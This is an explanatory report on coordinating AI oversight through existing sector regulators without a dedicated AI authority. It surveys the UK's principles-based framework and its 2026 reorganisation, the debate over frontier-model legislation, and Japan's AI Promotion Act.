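# Coordinating AI oversight across sector regulators without a central AI authority

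## What it means to oversee AI through existing regulators

In hub-and-spoke oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), existing regulators each oversee AI in their own field and one government body coordinates them. The United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan each run a version of this arrangement, and none has a regulator dedicated to AI. The authorities that already supervise banks oversee banks' use of AI, and those that already supervise health care oversee hospitals' use of it. A ministry, council or cabinet office is responsible for keeping the regulators' work consistent.

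Other governments have also relied mostly on existing bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI across twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. They included 53 ministries and departments, 33 regulators of a single industry, 15 data protection authorities and only nine dedicated AI regulators. Nearly four in five of the 144 existed before AI became part of their work.

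### Regulators and their remits

A regulator is a public body that makes firms and other organisations follow a particular set of laws. It may have the power to issue licences, demand documents, inspect premises, write detailed rules or impose fines, though few regulators can do all of these. These powers come from legislation, and a regulator that exceeds them risks losing in court. Its remit is the set of firms, activities and harms it may legally deal with.

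A sector regulator oversees one industry. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers financial firms, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medicines and medical devices. A cross-sector regulator enforces one kind of law in every industry. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies data protection law to banks, hospitals and supermarkets, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission does the same with equality law. A financial regulator knows how banks lend and is in regular contact with them, but it has no authority over a hospital that uses the same software as a bank. The ICO can oversee the software in both places, but only where the software handles personal data.

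Even listing the regulators can be difficult. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found more than 100 in the country, ranging in size from one person to thousands of employees. One of the researchers told Tech Monitor that nobody kept a central list.

The main argument for leaving AI to existing regulators is that its risks depend on where people use it. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, point out that software for high-risk medical decisions deserves closer scrutiny than software for supply chains, and that a regulator can issue guidance under existing law without waiting for a new statute. They add that such guidance protects people only as well as the legislation it is based on. They also expected the UK's approach to have the most trouble with general-purpose systems, which affect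 several sectors at once.

### The hub and its alternatives

Hub-and-spoke oversight has a coordinating body, unlike plain sector regulation, in which each regulator applies its own law to AI and consistency depends on whether regulators choose to talk to one another. A single AI regulator would hold the powers over AI in every industry. SCSP (2023), a US think tank, argued that such an agency would let fewer cross-cutting matters slip between existing departments but would take time and money to set up. The European Union combines approaches, with national authorities enforcing much of its AI Act and a central AI Office supervising general-purpose models.

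Regulators cooperate even without a coordinating body. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on how US agencies work together, reports that most of their joint policymaking is voluntary rather than required by Congress or the president. A coordinating body is therefore useful only if it adds to what regulators would have done anyway, and how much it can add depends on its powers.

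### Five degrees of coordinating power

Those powers run from weak to strong in five degrees:

1. Convene: the body brings regulators together to share plans and information.
2. Advise: it issues guidance or recommendations, which regulators are free to ignore.
3. Request action: it formally asks a particular regulator to deal with a particular matter. The regulator may have to consider the request and reply, but it can decline.
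4. Direct: it holds a power of direction, meaning a legal power to order a regulator to do something or to stop.
5. Act itself: it can investigate firms, give them orders or penalise them without going through another regulator.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, rank the provisions in US law on consultation between agencies, from those that only permit one agency to consult another to those that require it to obtain the other agency's agreement.

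Convening can need almost no formal structure. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several US departments who met regularly over lunch for twenty-five years to share information and work out common approaches. A proposal by the CBI, a British business group, would have added the second degree. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI governance hub advocated by UK business group* describes a hub inside government that would help coordinate regulators and give firms guidance and examples of good practice. The CBI wanted the hub to have no basis in an act of parliament and no enforcement powers.

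US financial regulation has an example close to the fourth degree. The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings the heads of the main financial regulators together under the Treasury Secretary. Gersen (2013) explains in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* that a 2010 law let the Council set aside a rule made by one of its members, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Another member agency had to petition within ten days of the rule's publication, and two-thirds of the Council then had to vote against the rule on the ground that it endangered the banking system or financial stability. This power to block a rule is narrower than a power to tell a regulator what rule to write.

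Schwab and colleagues found 31 bodies created for AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only four had enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that so far has only been proposed in a bill.

A body can have more influence than its formal authority suggests. Under the US Endangered Species Act, an agency planning a major action must consult the government's wildlife agencies. Their opinion is technically advice, but Freeman and Rossi note that it can work as a veto in practice, because an agency that disregards it risks penalties and defeat in court. Advice carries this weight when ignoring it has consequences, and a coordinating body that rests on policy alone needs something other than the law to create those consequences.

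### Overlap and gap

An overlap is a case that falls within the remits of two or more regulators. A gap is a case that falls within no regulator's remit, or one where no regulator has the necessary power. Freeman and Rossi call the territory that agencies divide or hold in common "shared regulatory space". They prefer this term to "redundancy" because two agencies with the same task often bring different expertise and remedies to it.

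Gersen asks two questions about how a legislature divides a field between two agencies. The first is whether the agencies' remits overlap. The second is whether their remits together cover the whole field or leave a gap.

| | The remits cover the whole field | Part of the field is left out |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies share no ground | Neither overlap nor gap | Gap |
| The agencies share some ground | Overlap | Overlap and gap |

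The bottom right-hand cell matters most for AI. Several regulators can cover one part of a field while none covers another, so a long list of regulators with an interest in AI does not prove full coverage. It is also hard in practice to tell where coverage ends. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, calls the uncovered part "underlap" and observes that doubt over whether two agencies both have authority is closely related to doubt over whether either does.

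His scheme deals only with remits. A gap also exists when a regulator's remit covers a case but the regulator cannot compel anyone to act. Of the 144 bodies that Schwab and colleagues counted, 37 percent had no enforcement powers.

Hub-and-spoke oversight of AI most resembles what Freeman and Rossi call related assignments, where several agencies do much the same job in neighbouring fields. Their example is American food safety, which involves fifteen federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods, while the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat, poultry and processed eggs. Congress's auditors reviewed the system in 2008 and found inconsistent oversight and ineffective coordination. US financial regulation was divided in the same way. Five federal agencies supervised parts of the industry, and some non-bank institutions escaped supervision altogether.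 Freeman and Rossi warn that such division can make system-wide risks worse when no agency is responsible for the whole.

Legislatures nevertheless create some overlaps on purpose, partly as insurance. Gersen compares overlapping agencies to a car's seat belts and airbags, or a jet's several engines, where a second safeguard costs money but may work when the first fails. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig. If the agency in charge of drilling neglects its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspection may still catch the fault. A legislature may also want the expertise of more than one agency, or want to make capture harder. Capture happens when an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, and an industry must spend more to win over two regulators than to win over one.

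A legislature may also give agencies overlapping authority to make them compete. If agencies want to keep or expand their jurisdiction, the legislature can reward the one that builds expertise and take authority from the one that does not. Gersen suggests that a legislature might even leave a boundary vague so that each agency invests in expertise in the hope of gaining the disputed authority. Overlap can also result from political compromise. Lawmakers who disagree about car emissions, for instance, may give authority to both an environmental agency and a transport agency, expecting a result somewhere between what each agency would choose alone.

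The insurance argument is weaker for agencies than for engines because officials react to one another, and each agency may do less because it counts on the other. Gersen reports a formal model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which overlap helps the legislature when the agencies' aims are far from its own. When their aims are close to the legislature's, free-riding leads to worse results than a single agency would produce. Overlap also duplicates costs, and two agencies may read the same law differently.

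Many overlaps between regulators are unintended. In 2007 the US Supreme Court decided that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, which made the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over vehicle emissions overlap with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's fuel-economy rules. Most overlaps concerning AI are probably unintended too, since so many of the regulators involved got their remits before anyone had AI in mind. They may therefore lack the benefits of planned overlaps, but Freeman and Rossi think legislators are more willing to support coordination when an overlap was unintended.

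*Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) argues that how much regulators' remits overlap and how closely regulators coordinate are separate choices, and that lawmakers do harm by confusing them. Hub-and-spoke oversight changes how closely regulators coordinate but not how much their remits overlap. A coordinating body that can only convene, advise or request may help regulators decide who leads on a shared case, and it may notice and report a gap in their powers. It cannot fill that gap, because none of the regulators it brings together has the missing power.

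### Developers, deployers and a loan application

The developer of an AI model builds it, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. A firm that trains a model and then uses it is both. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, so it is used in many sectors. The legal concept comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which refers to models that show "significant generality" and that other firms can build into a variety of systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable at a given time. Some laws set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. A Californian law of 2025 sets the threshold for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> poses systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues stress that training establishes what a model can do, and that every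 system built on the model inherits those capabilities.

Suppose a British bank licenses a general-purpose model from an American developer and uses it to screen loan applicants. A year later, it turns out that the bank has been refusing applicants from some ethnic groups more often than other applicants with the same finances.

| Regulator | Ground for acting against the bank | Ground for acting against the developer |
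|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority | Unfair treatment of customers; poor control of the AI it uses | Normally none, unless the developer is itself a regulated firm or a designated critical supplier |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness | Losses or instability from unreliable lending decisions | Normally none, with the same exceptions |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Unlawful use of applicants' data; automated refusals without the required safeguards | Unlawful use of personal data in training, or of applicants' data for its own purposes |
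| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination in providing a service | Knowingly helping the bank to discriminate, which would be hard to show for a general tool |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Little on these facts | Mergers or abuse of market power, neither of which concerns the refusals |

The bank clearly falls under several regulators. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, a law firm's guide from early 2026, says that the FCA applies its existing rules to AI and stresses that senior managers are accountable, including for AI from an outside supplier. The bank therefore could not escape responsibility by blaming the developer. The ICO and the equality regulator could each open a separate case on the same refusals. Although the FCA had grounds to act, it had taken no enforcement action over AI when the guide was published.

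The developer is harder for regulators to reach, and the ICO has the strongest claim to oversee it. The ICO's plan for 2025/26 included getting assurances from developers about the personal information in their training data, and acting where unlawful training causes harm. A developer's responsibilities would depend largely on whether it decides how the data is used. When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, which sort people much as a loan screen does, it found that several had wrongly described themselves as mere processors of their clients' data and so avoided their own responsibilities. Some of the tools allowed filtering by protected characteristics, or inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity without a lawful basis. The suppliers accepted all of the ICO's roughly 300 recommendations. The competition authority has also examined developers, opening five merger investigations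 into AI partnerships from December 2023. It found that it lacked jurisdiction in four and cleared the fifth.

If the bias comes from the model itself, it may appear at every other lender that uses the model for the same purpose, and perhaps at insurers and employers. The FCA could press this bank to stop using the tool, but no regulator in the table has a clear power to make the developer test the model for the bias and correct it for all its customers. The same weakness exists outside Britain. Schwab and colleagues examined 97 provisions on general-purpose AI in sector-specific laws and guidance. Only 25 applied to developers, and only four, none of them enforceable, called for evaluating the model itself.

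## The United Kingdom: a coordinator without legal powers

The UK built its version of hub-and-spoke oversight in 2023 without passing a law. The coordinating body was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had created earlier that year. DSIT issued five principles for AI, asked existing regulators to apply them, and took on the job of identifying risks the regulators might miss. It had no legal power to make regulators apply the principles. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

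### The case for existing regulators

The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, rests on four claims: the harm AI can do depends on where people use it, existing regulators know those settings best, existing law already covers much of what can go wrong, and a new AI regulator would add confusion. The white paper also includes much of the evidence against these claims, because ministers reported what businesses and regulators had told them about the existing system's weaknesses.

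The government proposed to regulate the outcomes of particular uses of AI, and declined to assign levels of risk to whole industries or technologies, because harm depends on context. It compared a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop with one that helps with a medical diagnosis. The two may run on the same technology, but a mistake in the diagnosis can do far more damage. Even in critical infrastructure, software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery carries little risk. Regulators had told the government to consider also what is lost by not using AI, since a hospital or a steelworks may be less safe without it.

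This reasoning fits a model poorly when nobody has yet chosen a use for it. The white paper discusses "foundation models" (largely the same as general-purpose models) and acknowledges that researchers disagreed about how they worked, what risks they posed and even what they could do. The government nevertheless decided not to change who is legally responsible for AI yet. It thought that placing too much responsibility on the developers of these models because of how other firms might use them would hamper innovation.

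Regulators' existing work gave some support to the claim about their knowledge. In 2022, for example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had published a plan to clarify how medical device rules apply to software and AI. However, regulators who knew their industries did not necessarily understand AI, and the government acknowledged that some had limited capacity and little access to technical expertise. It expected uneven enforcement as a result. It also saw a risk that some regulators would begin to dominate by interpreting their remits broadly to fill perceived gaps.

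The UK government could point to several existing laws that apply to AI. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision. Data protection law requires organisations to process personal data fairly, product safety law covers many goods that contain AI, and consumer law requires that goods match their description. But according to the white paper, AI might create safety risks that product rules do not address, and it was unclear whether consumer law gave enough protection for services based on AI, or whether people could make up for any lack of protection by suing for damages.

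A law can also apply to a technology without covering the point at which it causes harm. The white paper's best example is the self-driving car. British road safety law worked largely by licensing human drivers, so it was of little use to regulators once software did the driving, and they could not solve the problem by themselves. The government also wrote that some AI risks arise across regulators' remits or in the gaps between them. Its framework created no new rights or routes to compensation for people harmed by AI.

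The government argued only briefly against a new cross-sector AI regulator, saying that it would introduce complexity and confusion and would probably conflict with the work of existing bodies. It raised speed as an objection to legislation, saying that rigid new requirements on businesses could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to technical change. Its case against a new regulator did not include the time needed to set one up.

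Businesses told ministers that existing regulators already made conflicting or uncoordinated demands, and that incoherent rules could drive a disproportionate number of small firms out of the market. The white paper illustrates the confusion with an invented company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which wants to set premiums with an algorithm. The company may have to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law, and it delays its product because it cannot work out what these laws require. The argument against a new regulator holds only if that regulator would add more confusion than it removed.

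All four claims are most convincing for a firm that uses AI for a known purpose, like the bank that screens loan applicants, and much weaker for the developer that supplied the bank's model.

### Five principles and seven functions

The government did not write a legal definition of AI. It described AI by two characteristics: adaptivity, meaning that a trained system can draw inferences its programmers did not foresee, and autonomy, meaning that some systems make decisions without a person's continuing control. Regulators could develop more specific definitions for their own fields. They were all to work from the same five principles, which build on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development:

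- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and organisations should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
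- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for an AI system at each stage of its supply and use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The UK government expected each regulator to apply the principles within its remit, publish guidance on how they fit with existing law, and write joint guidance with other regulators where their remits overlapped. A regulator could decide that a principle mattered little in its field. It would also have to choose between principles when they conflicted, as when checking an algorithm for fairness requires access to sensitive personal data.

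The principles gave regulators no additional powers. One regulator understood fairness as equality law, another understood it as the rules on how financial firms treat customers, and each could enforce only its own version. Some regulators told the government that they lacked a statutory basis even for considering the principles.

The coordinating work fell to what the government called central functions. In a policy paper of 2022 it had proposed only a small coordination layer, but the responses, from more than 130 organisations and individuals, pointed to a need for more. The white paper lists seven functions:

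| Function | What the government planned to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Keep a register of AI risks across the economy, settle with regulators who is responsible for new ones, and identify risks that nobody covers |
| Horizon scanning | Follow trends in AI and bring researchers, companies and others together to discuss them |
| Support for regulators | Write guidance on the principles, find out what prevents regulators from applying them, and help to resolve inconsistencies |
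| Monitoring and evaluation | Measure whether the whole arrangement works and advise ministers on changes |
| Support for innovators | Help firms through the rules, including with a "sandbox" in which they try out products under regulators' guidance |
| Education and awareness | Explain the rules to businesses and the public |
| International compatibility | Compare the UK's principles with other countries' rules |

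The risk function had the widest scope. It was to cover everyday harms as well as unlikely catastrophes, for which the government gave the examples of risks to human existence from artificial general intelligence and biological risks that AI makes worse. If an important risk fell outside every regulator's remit, officials would identify possible remedies, such as changing one of the remits, but they could not change a statutory remit themselves.

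The government chose to run these functions itself at first and left open whether an independent body might take over later. It considered the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of regulators, but concluded that the Forum was not set up to do all of this work. Whoever performed the functions was to support regulators without replacing their work or undermining their independence, which from the start ruled out a power to direct them.

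### The postponed duty

The government intended the principles to have no statutory basis for an initial period. After that, when there was time in Parliament, it expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. It reserved the right to drop the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well enough without it.

A regulator under such a duty would have had to show that it had considered the principles, but it could still have concluded that a particular principle required no action in its field. The duty would have reassured regulators that doubted whether their legislation let them consider the principles, and put some pressure on those that had ignored them. It would not have widened any regulator's remit or allowed a regulator to fine a firm for breaching a principle.

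The duty might nevertheless have strengthened the coordinating body indirectly. The government writes the principles, so it could have changed what every regulator had to consider by revising them. It still could not have told a regulator how to decide a case.

Industry mostly favoured starting without legislation, because that meant more flexibility and fewer burdens, while some businesses and regulators wanted firmer measures. In February 2024 the government replied to the consultation in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It kept the duty under review and said its decision would depend partly on the plans that regulators were about to publish and on a review of gaps in their powers. The duty remains a proposal.

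### What regulators planned in 2024

Alongside the reply, ministers wrote to thirteen regulators and to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department, asking each to publish an update on its approach to AI by 30 April 2024. The thirteen included the main regulators of finance, communications, competition, medicines, energy and personal data, as well as those for schools, examinations, legal services, nuclear power and workplace safety. The UK has a hundred or more regulators, and the government encouraged others to publish plans too.

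The UK government suggested that each regulator's plan describe what it was doing to meet the white paper's expectations, analyse the risks of AI in the activities it oversaw, compare its present ability to deal with AI with what it thought it needed, and say what it would do over the next twelve months. Regulators could decide the form and substance of their plans.

In much of what they published that spring, the regulators explained how their existing rules already served the five principles. The FCA matched each principle with parts of its own rulebook and planned another survey, with the Bank of England, of how financial firms use machine learning. The ICO pointed out that the principles closely resembled those of data protection law, which it already enforced. Ofcom, the communications regulator, concentrated on realistic fake media, the personalisation of content, and security. The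 medicines regulator planned more change to its rules than these three. It wanted to move many AI products into higher risk classes, which face closer checks before sale, and to set up a sandbox for AI medical devices.

These plans made it easier to see what individual regulators were doing. They were less useful for finding gaps, since each regulator started from its own remit and had little reason to discuss AI systems outside it. The government's review of powers and remits was better suited to finding gaps because it was meant to look at all the regulators together.

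DSIT had begun to build its central functions by then. It had recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor risks across sectors, and planned to consult on the risk register during 2024. It published guidance for regulators on the principles, promised a steering committee of officials and regulators by the spring, and announced £10 million to help regulators develop their skills and tools. Ministers now argued more strongly for a hub than they had a year earlier, writing that regulators could not deal successfully with AI by "acting in isolation".

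### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham broke up DSIT on becoming prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, divides its work among three departments:

| Responsibility | Department since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models | Cabinet Office |
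| Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's own staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. The office includes a new AI Taskforce. According to the UK government's 24 July press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce directs and carries out the government's AI strategy and leads AI adoption across the public sector. AISI also moved to this office, though the fact sheet gives its destination more loosely as the Cabinet Office.

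The Taskforce's reporting lines are more complicated than ministers have sometimes suggested. According to the press release, the Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who leads it and attends Cabinet. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports to the prime minister. Narayan's October statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), described the Taskforce itself as "reporting directly to the Prime Minister".

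Vallance had earlier reviewed the regulation of new technologies as the government's chief scientific adviser. The 2023 white paper cites his warning that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation, and he also recommended the sandbox. The government modelled the new Taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, with which he is closely associated, and asked it to support economic growth and improve public services. The new Taskforce's announced tasks do not include coordinating regulators.

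The government explained the reorganisation by saying that technology and innovation are the foundation of all industry, culture and public services rather than separate sectors, and so belong in the departments responsible for those areas. It wanted the centre of government to drive AI adoption because it considered the task urgent. It said it put online safety with media and telecoms because the old boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media had dissolved.

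The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, its researcher Heloise Dunlop argued that DSIT had been able to consider AI together with other new technologies, digital infrastructure and the government's own computer systems. Narayan now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service or the in-house team that builds AI tools for the public sector. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up.

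Dunlop concedes that DSIT had trouble influencing other departments in its early days. This is the best argument for the move, since a coordinating body with no legal powers depends on influence, and a unit close to the prime minister may have more of it. Dunlop doubts that the move will work, noting that the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments when it was part of the Cabinet Office. Influence over departments would help only indirectly with regulators, many of which operate independently of ministers. It could matter most when a regulator needs a wider remit, because a department usually has to prepare the legislation.

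On 3 August the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026), which had scrutinised DSIT, wrote to all three departments that had inherited DSIT's work.

The July announcements assign AI strategy, public sector adoption and AISI, but it is unclear who now performs the central functions of maintaining the risk register, supporting regulators and monitoring the framework. The Cabinet Office is the department most likely to perform them because it holds AI strategy and, apparently, policy on regulation. Narayan (2026), in a letter from that department on 23 September, told a Commons committee that the government was examining how the existing regulatory framework needed to respond as AI developed.

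Some work on risk has continued since the reorganisation. In October Narayan said the government was planning how to respond when AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. The plans involve the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI. But dealing with emergencies is only part of what the white paper proposed, and it does little to help a regulator apply the five principles to ordinary cases.

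### The promised bill on powerful models

In its 2024 reply to the consultation, the UK government also became less reluctant to regulate developers than it had been in the white paper. It accepted that highly capable general-purpose models posed a particular challenge to a system that regulates AI by the context in which it is used. It made a case for binding requirements on the small number of companies that develop these models, while existing regulators would continue to make rules for the use of AI. It expected that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but it set no date and said it would legislate once it was confident that this was the right thing to do.

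The Labour Party went further in its July 2024 election manifesto, promising binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won, the government said in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out its legislative programme, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for such companies, but it did not include an AI bill. By the middle of 2025, ministers had delayed the legislation by at least a year and were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

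In his September letter, Narayan said he was still considering the full range of possible interventions. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the Burnham government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He recalled that early laws protecting children in British factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them, and concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. AISI has no powers comparable to those of the factory inspectors, who could enter a mill and enforce the law there.

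That same month the government sought some powers of this kind by a different route. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article critical of the move, described a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee, a cross-party group of House of Commons members, identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

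On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI in a BBC interview. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026), he said that compulsory independent tests before release would be counter-productive because developers might withhold their best models from Britain, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quoted him from the same interview as saying that the matter was "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

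The strength of Reynolds's argument depends on how developers would react, which the available figures indicate only roughly. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. The EU has a law on general-purpose models and the UK does not, so the gap of four percentage points is consistent with regulation causing some delayed or withheld releases. But the EU's other technology rules also differ from the UK's, and most of the UK's delayed or withheld releases evidently occurred without any frontier AI law.

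Reynolds's position may be consistent with the October amendment, because a power to demand tests from a particular company is narrower than a duty on every developer to have each new model tested before release. Still, the broad requirements on developers that ministers had discussed since 2024 looked less likely in December 2026 than at any time since Labour took office.

### Where the UK stands on the five degrees

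The British coordinating body can convene regulators and advise them, the first two of the five degrees of power. The February 2024 letters came close to the third, a formal request for action. They named regulators and set a deadline, but they asked for plans rather than action on a specific problem, and the regulators had no legal duty to reply. The 2023 framework gave the government no power to act against firms itself or to direct regulators to apply the principles. AISI examines models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers and is not a regulator, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted.

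Regulators have had other reasons to cooperate. Publishing their plans exposed them to comparison with one another, and the possibility of a statutory duty gave them reason to show they could manage without one. That pressure has probably weakened as the duty has become less likely. The government can still ask Parliament to change a regulator's remit, but this is a slow way to deal with a single case.

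If the amendment to the cyber bill becomes law, ministers will be able to act directly against some AI developers, which is the fifth degree of power. They will still have no general power to tell the FCA or the medicines regulator how to oversee AI.

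## Japan: a coordinator led by the prime minister

Japan, unlike Britain, set up its coordinating body by statute. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, created an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters made up of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet. The Act gives the Headquarters no power to fine firms or give orders to regulators. Its influence depends on the rank of its members and on powers that ministries already hold under other laws.

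### What the Act requires of the state and of businesses

The Act is a basic law, which sets principles and government duties and leaves binding rules to other laws. Its main aim is economic. Article 1 of the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), gives the purpose as promoting AI research and use to benefit citizens' lives and the economy. Japan had fallen behind in both research and use. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, cites a Stanford University ranking that put the country twelfth in the world for private investment in AI. The fourth of the Act's five principles addresses the risk that misuse of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

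The state has to write a national AI plan, issue guidelines in line with international norms, train specialists, study how people use and misuse AI, and use AI in its own offices. Article 10 also requires it to take any legislative and financial measures needed for these tasks. In *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the law firm White & Case interprets this requirement as a way for the government to introduce more specific AI laws later.

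Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI must endeavour to use it actively, to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the second duty as one to "endeavor to cooperate", a common formula in Japanese legislation. In the official translation, that softer wording applies to research institutes and citizens, while businesses "must cooperate". The difference matters little in practice because the Act attaches no penalty to either version.

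### From a case of harm to a piece of advice

Article 16 is the part of the Act closest to a power of investigation. It sets out four steps for the government:

1. Collect information on how people develop and use AI, in Japan and abroad.
2. Analyse cases in which the use of AI for a wrongful purpose, or by inappropriate methods, has infringed citizens' rights or interests.
3. Consider what to do about them.
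4. Give guidance, advice or information to developers, businesses and others, or take "other necessary measures".

The article does not let officials demand documents, enter premises or summon witnesses. They have to work from public information and what companies choose to tell them.

Officials began the first two studies before the Headquarters existed, and the Headquarters received the results in September 2025. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*, the paper that reports them, covers sexual deepfakes and the use of AI in hiring and staff appraisal. (Japan's Cabinet Office handles policy that crosses ministries and provides the Headquarters' staff.)

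For the deepfake study, officials examined about fifty web apps reputed to produce such images. Only a few still could, because the cloud companies hosting the others had cut them off or warned them for breaking their terms of service. Downloadable software was a bigger problem. More than 10,000 image and video programs were available online, some of which could make sexual deepfakes, along with instructions that a secondary school pupil could follow. A charity that supports victims reported that the targets were increasingly ordinary people instead of celebrities. It had recorded more cases in March and April, probably because people were misusing graduation albums.

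The hiring study was more reassuring and found no major problems. The companies that officials interviewed described steps they took to keep their systems fair, though officials suspected that some newer interview products had received less care. In a survey of job-seekers in their early twenties, 22 percent had been interviewed by AI. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the use of AI in staff appraisal was 11 percent in Japan, compared with 36 percent in the EU and 90 percent in the United States.

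Both studies ended at the third step. The Cabinet Office committed to keep monitoring deepfakes and to consider countermeasures with the relevant ministries. For hiring, it committed to do so only if the need arose. The most effective action in either study came from the cloud companies enforcing their own contracts.

A firm that ignores advice under Article 16 breaks no order and faces no fine under the Act. The government can then ask again, change the law, or hand the matter to a ministry with powers under another statute. It may also be able to name the firm publicly. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese press reports that officials could do this in serious cases, and suggests that it would strongly deter firms because Japanese business culture values reputation highly. The Act does not mention naming firms, so that power would have to rest on its general wording about information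 and other necessary measures. Requests can go unanswered for a time. In January 2026, X Corp had yet to respond to a request for changes to its Grok model, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026).

### The Headquarters and the ministries

The prime minister chairs the Headquarters. The chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are its deputies, and all the other ministers are members. The Headquarters drafts the national AI plan, promotes the plan's implementation, proposes important policies and carries out "overall coordination". It first met on 12 September 2025. Its meetings are private, though it normally publishes its papers and a summary of the discussion.

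Two bodies work beneath it. One is a promotion council of about forty senior officials from across government, led by the AI strategy minister, according to White & Case. The other is an expert panel appointed by the prime minister, whose members include professors, lawyers, executives from companies such as Sony and NEC, and the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The minutes of the panel's meeting on 4 November 2025 (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要*, 2025) list officials from most of the government as observers, including the casino regulator and the Imperial Household Agency. At that meeting, the panel agreed to set up six working groups.

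Under Article 25, the Headquarters may ask the heads of ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents, opinions, explanations and other cooperation. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it may also ask anyone else, including private companies. The Act sets no penalty for refusing either kind of request.

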